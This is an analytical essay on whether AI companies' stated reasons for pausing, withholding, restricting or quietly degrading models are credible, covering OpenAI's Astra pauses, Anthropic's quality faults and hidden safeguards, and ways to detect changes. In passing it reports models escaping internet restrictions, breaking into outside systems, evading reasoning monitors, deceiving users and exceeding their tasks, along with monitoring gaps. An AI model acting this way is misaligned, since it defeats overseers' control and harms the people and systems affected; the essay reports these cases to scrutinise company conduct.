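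OpenAI wrote this rule sixteen months before applying it, so it can't have designed the threshold to justify slowing Astra. That makes OpenAI's reason easier to test than Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview, a step no published rule required.

However, OpenAI stopped less work than a literal reading of the rule would suggest. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to release the model eventually. OpenAI could argue that being unable to rule out that a model is Critical is different from the model reaching the threshold. It could also argue that the stricter requirements were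 the missing standard. In that case, the duty to halt lasted less than a day, because OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before the announcement.

In 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it rated Astra Critical under the old definition. The rule is good evidence of why OpenAI acted in August, but it doesn't explain how much work OpenAI chose to stop. The rule will also be less useful for testing later decisions if OpenAI revises it each time a model reaches Critical.

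The framework also has some legal force. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore California law, by releasing a coding model. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its safety practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union. So an executive who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would also have wanted to follow the framework in August.

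### The August pauses

OpenAI described the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and expanded its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing when it published the post. News reports differed on how much had stopped. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a pause in "some aspects" of training, whereas an agency report in Business Standard, *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, described a pause in "much of its model development". OpenAI has not said what share of its training it stopped, so either description could be right.

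OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face break-in and the possibility that Astra was Critical. They probably apply to different parts of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company paused training for two weeks after the break-in and does not mention Astra's rating as a cause. It gives no dates for the pause, but if the pause began soon after the July break-in, most of it was over before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August. The rating better explains why the largest run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August.

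There is some evidence that OpenAI's staff were giving the security explanation before the company publicised it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The talk was public, but Dalton was speaking to specialists, before either of OpenAI's August posts.

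OpenAI also published test results to support the Critical rating. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from twenty serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. During that test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Working with OpenAI's experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

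These results nearly meet the first condition for a Critical rating, but they involve only one browser and one operating system, and the condition requires "many" important systems. OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence or applied the threshold cautiously. Outside evidence also suggests the danger was real. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. The institute ran these tests in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

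OpenAI's reason for limiting work on Astra is supported, and so is the Hugging Face break-in as the reason for the two-week pause.

### What a costly pause proves

A pause is better evidence of a company's concern if it is expensive, because a company that didn't believe in the danger would be less willing to pay for it. But the company may also gain from pausing in ways that have nothing to do with safety. It will pause if:

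value it places on the added safety + other benefits > cost of the pause

Rearranging this gives the least that the company must care about safety:

value it places on the added safety > cost of the pause − other benefits

Suppose a pause costs a company $300 million but saves it $200 million by helping it keep staff and avoid lawsuits. The pause then shows only that the company valued the added safety at more than $100 million. If those savings were $350 million instead, the company would have paused even if it cared nothing about safety.

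OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It did estimate that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored, an expense that continues after a pause ends. The pause itself may have been less expensive than it seems, because OpenAI could have used some of the processors freed by the pause for other work.

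The pause also had other benefits for OpenAI. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but that more researchers would have left without a pause. The federal government was working out how to review models before release, and OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra. OpenAI was also expected to go public, which gave it a reason to avoid another embarrassing incident, though investors dislike delays too.

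Competition gave OpenAI more to lose by pausing in August. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. In February, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause training in some circumstances, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, provided it says so publicly and stays more careful than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its August posts, though its conditions may not have been met.

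Pausing training while rivals continue gives them time to catch up, which adds a fair amount of weight to OpenAI's stated reason for the August pause. Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about slowing down in order to control the market. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* mentions that accusation in its coverage of OpenAI's call for international standards. Rules could favour large companies, and a company that has paused its own training is in a better position to ask for them. But nobody has shown that OpenAI expected to gain more from the pause than it lost.

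### Limits on Astra at its launch

OpenAI initially allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version with extra safety checks, which OpenAI warned could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users might have to approve a flagged action, while a task running through the API would stop. OpenAI therefore risked annoying businesses that pay for the API, which are among its best customers.

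The evidence supports the stated reason for these limits. OpenAI's own tests show why it would worry about who used Astra's hacking skills, and in 2025 its framework already listed restricting access to trusted people as a possible safeguard.

OpenAI's claim that the safeguards made Astra safe enough to release is more doubtful. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 percent, but that still left other safeguards to catch about one request in twelve. OpenAI also tested whether a model given a very hard task would try to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did.

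On the day of the release, OpenAI disclosed a less favourable result in its *Safety overview* (2026). One of its safeguards is monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before acting. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The monitoring was therefore less reliable than OpenAI would have liked. A company interested only in publicity would have left this out, so the disclosure makes the favourable results somewhat more believable.

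The AI Security Institute's result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date". OpenAI found that Astra stayed within its instructions much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but the institute found it more likely to make unauthorised attacks. They used different tests, and a more capable model may behave well in most situations but do more damage in the few where it misbehaves.

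### What happened on 20 September

OpenAI reported on 25 September that five days earlier, a research model had got past internet restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's account of the report, monitoring software alerted staff after fifteen minutes, but they did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

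Under the new procedure OpenAI had promised in August, staff who received a highest-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within thirty minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert had that priority, they took two and a half hours, about five times as long as the procedure allowed. The August safeguards had detected the problem but had not stopped it quickly, which would be a good reason to halt more than one training run.

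Not every press report tied the pause to that escape. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions the pause right after other cases, in which OpenAI's agents had accessed government websites, and does not mention any event on 20 September. A reader could easily conclude that those cases triggered the pause. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that agents had targeted systems run by the United Nations and the Australian government, but attributes the pause to the agent that contacted a public chatbot.

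The dates favour OpenAI's account. The company later said it resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day a model escaped its restrictions. If the other incidents had triggered the pause, this timing would be a coincidence. (An agency report carried by NDTV, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, dates the escape to 2 September, probably by dropping the zero from 20.) All these dates come from OpenAI, though, and both explanations could be true. After its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had more reason to stop all its most capable models when another one escaped.

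During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several ways to reach the internet, which the company says it fixed before restarting. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access. One would expect these steps if containment was the real concern. On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported finding new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

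The evidence supports OpenAI's stated reason for the September pause, though earlier incidents probably contributed. The company disclosed the pause within five days but did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, 22 days after it restarted. During those three weeks, the public could easily have thought that OpenAI was still pausing training as a precaution.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

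Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its task without checking back, but was less likely to give up when a task became difficult.

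These faults and this improvement could well be related, because a model that learns to keep going when it meets an obstacle may also learn to get around obstacles its users put there on purpose. Jain described this kind of trade-off, which makes the explanation more specific than a general appeal to safety.

But almost all the evidence comes from OpenAI. Most of the press reports repeat the Journal's interview, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, credits the New York Times. None of these reports says how often the model deceived anyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) returned to the subject in November, but its summary says only that the company needed more time to meet its own safety requirements. OpenAI had published far more about GPT-6 Astra, which it wanted to sell.

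When OpenAI shelved the model, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, according to Asianet Newsable. Sam Altman had just joined other executives in calling for slower development, so releasing a model that had failed his own company's tests would have looked hypocritical. These pressures are compatible with OpenAI's stated reason, the failed tests, because releasing a model that had passed would have been much less risky in court and in Congress.

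A commercial explanation is a more serious rival because it doesn't require the model to have had any faults. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had released a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, only the week before. By mid-November it had replaced that with GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $10 per million it wrote. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives these prices and says that GPT-6.2 Astra's, $8 and $40, were 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have cost $10 and $50:

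$8 ÷ 0.8 = $10 and $40 ÷ 0.8 = $50

GPT-6.1 Sol cost a fifth as much as the Astra model then on sale, but how close it came in quality is less clear. OpenAI's best comparison is between the two GPT-6.2 models, where Sol scored within half a point of Astra on one programming test at about a fifth of the cost. If the two GPT-6.1 models were nearly as close, many customers would hardly have missed GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI gave up less by withholding it than the headlines suggested.

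The delay was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, so the money already spent on it may not have been wasted. OpenAI lost only the sales that GPT-6.1 Astra would have added to those of GPT-6 Astra and Sol during those weeks. But the cancellation was embarrassing, because it came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5.

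The shelving is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than the August pause, when OpenAI delayed its largest training run while its main rival wasn't slowing down. OpenAI's stated reason could still be true even though it gave up little by shelving the model. If it had simply decided that it didn't need another Astra model that month, it could have shelved the unreleased model without comment. Instead, OpenAI told the Journal that the model deceived people, which gave critics a quotation to use against the company but also let it show that its internal checks could stop a release.

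The stated reason is probably true, but outsiders can't test it yet. They could if OpenAI published the results of the same tests for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, together with the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and its date. If GPT-6.1 Astra did clearly worse than the models released before and after it, that would support the stated reason. If GPT-6.2 Astra was just as deceptive as GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would have to explain why GPT-6.2 Astra was fit to sell in November.

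## Complaints that models are quietly made worse

Users often complain that a model has become worse, and many suspect that the developer weakened it to save money. The developer usually denies this and names another cause. Companies tend to announce retirements and pauses in advance, but they explain these apparent declines only after users complain, and sometimes they have to investigate first.

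Answers can get worse because engineers accidentally introduced a fault, because the company accepted slightly worse answers in return for speed or lower costs, or because it added a safety measure that weakens some answers or diverts some requests. These causes look alike to users. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raises another possibility, that nothing has changed except users' expectations, which rise until they notice flaws they used to overlook.

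### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, attributed the decline to three separate faults.

- From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. This happened to 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour.
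- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some processors made Claude occasionally choose wildly improbable text, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that picks Claude's next word and removed a patch that had been hiding an older bug. The program sometimes lost the most probable word altogether.

Anthropic added, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It blamed the faults alone.

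The faults were almost certainly real. Anthropic published dates, affected models and fragments of code, and producing stray Thai characters would not have saved it money. But outsiders can't test whether the faults explain all the complaints. Only one of the faults Anthropic has identified was active when people started complaining, and it was then affecting fewer than one in a hundred requests to one model.

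The denial covers only Anthropic's intentions. Two of the faults involved code meant to make Claude run faster, and the load-balancing change made the misrouting much worse. So Anthropic's efforts to serve many people efficiently did lower quality, though by accident. Anthropic later replaced the faster method of picking words with an exact one, even though it was slightly less efficient. This fits the denial, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic had found that the exact method was no longer much slower.

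The company's first description also made the problem sound smaller than it was. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a notice from early September that the misrouting affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. About a week later, Anthropic disclosed that roughly 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had had at least one message misrouted. Both statements can be true, because programmers send a lot of requests. If 0.8 percent of requests go wrong at random, somebody who sends 45 has about a 30 percent chance of being affected at least once:

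1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30

A user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there, so the errors did not fall on users at random. As with OpenAI's 0.1 percent figure for GPT-4o, the small number was accurate, but customers could learn little from it about their own chances of being affected.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code spread in March 2026. Many users thought Anthropic was short of processors, a suspicion that later arose about Claude Mythos Preview too. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson denied the company degraded its models to cope with demand. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. All three began as deliberate decisions, but Anthropic expected only one to make answers worse.

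| Change | In force | Why Anthropic made it | Did it expect worse answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude thought less by default | 4 March to 7 April | Long waits and heavy use of tokens | Yes, slightly |
| Claude Code deleted old reasoning when a user resumed a session after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | To make resuming faster and cheaper | No, but a bug repeated the deletion on every turn |
| A new instruction limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | A new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy | No, weeks of tests had found no loss |

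The bug in the second change was clearly a mistake, because a company trying to save money would not have raised its own costs on purpose. The bug made Claude forget why it was doing things, and it also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored work that makes repeated requests cheaper. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Anthropic deliberately instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final reply, but did not expect this to worsen its performance. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3 percent drop.

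Anthropic deliberately traded quality for speed when it lowered the default effort. Its tests had shown that the medium setting gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. This is hard to reconcile with its statement, in the same post, that "We never intentionally degrade our models." The statement is true if "models" means only the weights, which hadn't changed, but people using Claude Code were getting worse answers because of a setting Anthropic had chosen.

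Anthropic told users about the new default through a pop-up and an entry in its list of updates, so the change wasn't secret, though many people missed it. Users could switch back in Claude Code, but Nolan reports that paying users of Claude's desktop version could not.

It is less clear why Anthropic wanted Claude to think less. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said users had complained that it used too many tokens. The April post focused more on waits so long that the screen seemed frozen. Both reasons could be true, but the one about tokens is closely tied to the shortage that Anthropic denies was a cause. Users worry about tokens partly because Anthropic limits how much they can use, and it had tightened those limits at busy times. With plenty of spare processors, it could have raised the limits instead, though the long waits would still have been a problem.

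Anthropic says it restored the higher setting on 7 April, during a period of outages and tight limits. This is evidence that a shortage wasn't the only reason for lowering it, although angry customers may have left the company little choice. The date is slightly puzzling because a week later Nolan was still reporting Cherny's plan to test the higher setting for some business customers, but she may have been relying on an older comment.

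Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, provided some independent evidence about what changed. According to InfoQ (2026), she analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 actions and found that Claude had begun editing code after reading fewer files and seemed to reason less. Cherny objected that Anthropic had only stopped displaying the full reasoning. That could explain why the logs contained less reasoning, but not why Claude read fewer files.

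InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for Anthropic's account, but the dates don't match perfectly. The change Laurenzo reported began in late February, before any of the three changes Anthropic listed. Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason, in early February, and didn't address in its April account whether this contributed.

The evidence supports most of Anthropic's explanation of what went wrong. It also supports the claim that speed was one reason for the lower default, but outsiders can't test whether a shortage of processors mattered more.

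### Safety measures that look like decline

In one example, OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that it would switch some emotional conversations from the model a user had chosen to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might also use GPT-5. Wu records both statements.

When OpenAI had a different model answer in place of GPT-4o, someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could suddenly get a cooler reply and mistakenly conclude that OpenAI had altered GPT-4o. OpenAI had disclosed in advance that it would switch models this way, but people couldn't tell from a general announcement which model had written a particular message.

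Safety is a plausible reason for the switching. In the scripted tests described earlier, a small GPT-5 model handled crises better than GPT-4o. Reasoning models also usually write more text, so using one would tend to cost OpenAI more. But the switching also moved people towards the models OpenAI wanted them to use. To test the stated reason, outsiders would need to know which conversations OpenAI switched and whether those users were better off.

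Anthropic went further in June 2026 by deliberately hiding a safety measure from the people it affected. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card for Claude Fable 5, which said the model would give weaker help with building frontier language models. Anthropic would rewrite the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

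The LessWrong essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's launch post listed three other kinds of safeguard but not this one. Researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and promised to make the safeguard visible. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go openly to an Opus model.

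Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Another possible explanation is that it wanted to hold back competitors. In one heading of its system card, Anthropic called the restrictions "competitive use safeguards", and it noted that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. The restrictions also applied to a type of request, regardless of how careful the developer was. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research.

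Yet a company that sincerely believed it was more careful than its rivals would do the same, so outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. Neither motive required secrecy. The LessWrong essay suggests that a hidden safeguard is harder to get around because attackers can't tell when they have triggered it, but its author asks why Anthropic didn't also hide its safeguards on hacking and biology. Secrecy also kept users from reporting when Anthropic had mistakenly weakened answers to harmless requests.

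Even a visible safeguard can look like lost ability in a test. Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls from 93 to 56 percent if refusals count as wrong answers, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### How outsiders detect a change

The simplest way to check whether a model has got worse is to ask it the same questions on different dates and compare its scores. A model's answers vary, so a small test can be misleading. Suppose a model normally gets 80 percent of questions right. If someone asks it 100 questions today and 100 next month, the second score will be at least five points lower about one time in five, even if the model hasn't changed. If a thousand users did this, about two hundred would see such a fall, and they would be the most likely to post about it.

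To tell a real fall from 80 to 75 percent from chance, a tester needs far more answers. The usual formula is:

trials on each date = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The number 7.84 gives a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall of this size. With the rates in the example:

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

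So the tester needs about 1,090 answers on each date. Repeating a fixed set of questions can reduce this number, because questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong add no random variation. But rare faults need much larger tests. Suppose the early misrouting had its worst possible effect and 0.8 percent of requests failed completely. The overall score would fall only from 80 to 79.4 percent, and the tester would need roughly 62,000 answers on each date to detect the drop, so it isn't surprising that Anthropic's own tests missed the misrouting.

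Scores also don't show changes that leave the number of correct answers the same, so some methods compare the answers themselves, including the shuffling test that researchers tried on Grok. Some APIs also report the probability the model assigned to each word. Small changes in these probabilities can reveal that something is different even when the text looks the same.

Testers use fingerprinting to try to identify which model is answering. They ask short questions that different models tend to answer differently, and record how often each answer appears. If the pattern later matches another model better, the developer may have switched models. Some developers also attach a version label to each reply, but outsiders have to trust that the label is accurate.

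Testers also have to check the product that people are complaining about. Anthropic said its spring 2026 changes did not affect the API, so tests run through the API would not have detected the worse answers that Claude Code users were getting.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), a well-known early study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, shows how easily a real change can be misread. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of their programs that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 percent. But the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the researchers tried to run the code without removing them.

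GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers also fell, from 98 to 2 percent, but every number in the original test was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none, so neither was checking whether the numbers were prime. GPT-4's behaviour had changed a great deal, which is a serious problem for anyone whose software depends on it, but these results did not show that it had lost an ability.

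### The Silent Updates study

Outsiders would have less need to detect changes if developers disclosed them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) measures how well nine developers disclose changes. It counts an undisclosed change as a silent update only if it materially affects what users experience. Such a change can involve safety filters, written instructions or the system that assigns requests to models, even when the weights stay the same.

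They asked 29 questions in seven areas: version names, lists of changes, differences between chat products and APIs, retirement rules, safety evaluations, whether results can be repeated, and whether outsiders can monitor the service. The nine developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 percent. OpenAI scored the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two points didn't apply to Cohere.

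| What the developer does | Number out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or numbered version names in its API | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a way for customers to fix a version in place | 5 |
| Flags safety-related changes in its list of updates | 2 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 |

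The developers published many safety results, but outsiders could not verify that those results applied to the model they were using. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes tests of "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API customers see a dated snapshot, and the card doesn't connect those names to it. Anthropic alone named an exact version, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. Customers still could not check that the weights, instructions and filters behind that name matched the ones Anthropic had tested.

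A stable name can also hide changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through nineteen months and ten documented releases. Developers were better at announcing new models than at describing changes to existing ones, which only three or four of the nine did (the paper gives both figures). None of the seven developers with a chat product disclosed which dated snapshot the product used.

Some of this secrecy seems unnecessary. Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven companies that host other developers' models. Only Together AI disclosed how far it had compressed the weights. Compression makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a researcher can check later whether the version is identical. More disclosure is therefore technically possible, though OpenAI or Anthropic might still not want competitors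 to know how they run their models.

Contracts can also discourage outside testing. Six of the nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking directly or forbid competing uses broadly enough to deter testers. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and news reports linked the decision partly to benchmarking.

The scores are fairly rough. One person assigned them all, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified each one but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how far two raters would have agreed. The total also includes factors such as the length of notice before a retirement, which has little to do with silent updates. A low score means that outsiders could find little evidence of disclosure, not that the company was secretly changing its models. The finding that no developer allowed full verification is more reliable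 than the ranking, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

They propose requiring developers to re-evaluate a model after a large change in its abilities or refusals, update its documentation when its behaviour drifts past a set threshold, and log changes to parts of the system such as instructions, filters and computing budgets. The logging rule would have covered Claude Code's lower effort setting and its limit on the length of replies. But none of these rules would require developers to give their reasons for a change.

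### Why detection can't identify a reason

If a careful monitor found that Claude Code's success rate had fallen from 80 to 75 percent, the cause could be misrouted requests, less thinking, an instruction to be brief or an overactive safety filter. The pattern can narrow this down a little, since a safety filter should affect some subjects much more than others, while a lower effort setting should make replies faster. But it can't show whether a company wanted faster replies for its customers' sake or its own.

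Comparing Claude's answers at busy and quiet times would only partly test Anthropic's claim that it never lowers quality because of demand. The claim would be more believable if answers were just as good at the busiest times, but worse answers could be caused by a bug rather than a decision by Anthropic. One of the 2025 bugs appeared only when the processors handled certain numbers of requests together, and that number can depend on how many people are using Claude.

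## Records and outside reviews that could test a reason

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a company changed a model, but not why. They could learn more from a record that managers wrote when they made the decision, or from a reviewer who could read the company's files and question its staff. Developers have begun to give outside reviewers access, but mostly to study models' behavior rather than executives' decisions.

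### What a decision record would contain

A decision record is a short document that managers complete before they announce that they will retire, retrain or restrict a model. It gives the date, the people who decided, the options they considered, each reason with its supporting data, any dissent, and what would make them reverse the decision. For each reason, managers should also write down what they would have done without it, and they should include reasons they don't plan to make public.

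Suppose Tarn, the invented developer from earlier, retires a model called Heron.

| Entry | Tarn's record |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March, two weeks before the announcement; access ends in June |
| Decision-makers | Head of product, after advice from the heads of infrastructure, safety and legal |
| Options | Retire Heron, raise its price, or keep it on slower hardware |
| First reason | Low use. From December to February, 0.8 percent of users chose Heron on a typical day. A quarter of users had access to it. Without this reason: retire it in September. |
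| Second reason | Shortage of processors. Heron occupies 640, and a new model needs them in July. Without this reason: keep Heron. |
| Dissent | Head of research: Tarn is keeping another model, Wren, which has fewer users |
| Reversal | Restore Heron if Tarn has 2,000 spare processors for sixty days |

Tarn then tells customers that it retired Heron because few people used it. Readers can use the record to apply all six tests. Tarn had the usage figures before it decided, so the reason passes the timing test. Readers can work out that 3.2 percent of those with access chose Heron (0.8 ÷ 0.25), and they can learn from the dissent that Tarn kept a similar model. They can also see that Tarn left the shortage out of its announcement. Outsiders can use the reversal condition to decide what to look for later. The managers' answers about what they would otherwise have done are evidence about the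 counterfactual, although people can misjudge this.

Tarn's public reason is incomplete. Low use brought the retirement forward by three months, but Tarn would have kept the model if there had been no shortage.

A real record could be just as decisive. One for Claude Mythos Preview could show whether the safeguards or the processors were ready first.

### How to seal a record

A cryptographic hash of the original record would expose any changes a company made after somebody sued. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, from which nobody can reconstruct the file. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one.

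Tarn would add a long random number to its record, so that nobody could find the contents by hashing likely guesses. It would then publish the record's hash somewhere it couldn't alter later, such as a newspaper or an independent timestamping service. When Tarn released the record, anyone could recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

A dishonest company might try to prepare two versions of the record with the same hash and release whichever suited it. With SHA-256, a common hash function, it would need to try roughly this many files:

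2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

At a billion billion attempts a second, finding two different records with the same 256-bit hash would take about ten trillion years. The company could much more easily seal two different records and never mention one of them. To prevent this, the company would have to publish exactly one hash with each announcement.

The hash proves that the record existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that managers wrote the record before they decided, or that they told the truth, because a false record can be hashed as easily as an honest one. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, used hashes to check a list of 22 model retirements. The hashes matched, but they note that a match doesn't extend the list's coverage or confirm its release dates.

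Sealing still makes lying riskier, because managers have to commit to one story before they know which emails or witnesses will emerge.

### What developers already publish

Developers' retirement pages list dates and usually replacements, which makes them useful for the timing test if someone saves old copies. In April 2026, for example, Google's release notes said two Gemini models would retire on 16 October, but Ku and Siddiqui found 20 October in Google's current table. Retirement pages don't record who made a decision or what else they considered.

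System cards contain more reasoning, and Anthropic used one to explain why it withheld Mythos Preview. But developers write these cards around a model's release, long before they retire it. The Silent Updates study also found that outsiders can't confirm that they are using the model the developer tested.

Anthropic has promised to write reports on retired models. These sound closer to a decision record, because they will include interview transcripts and the company's own analysis of how people used each model. But Anthropic didn't promise to publish the reports or to explain in them why it retired the model. It has publicly described only a few remarks by Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 3, which it selected itself.

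The interviews also can't provide firsthand evidence of why managers retired a model, because the model wasn't present when they made the decision. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* quotes users who think Claude is more reserved with Anthropic's staff and want outsiders to conduct some of the interviews. Outside interviewers might get franker answers about the model's preferences, but they wouldn't solve this problem.

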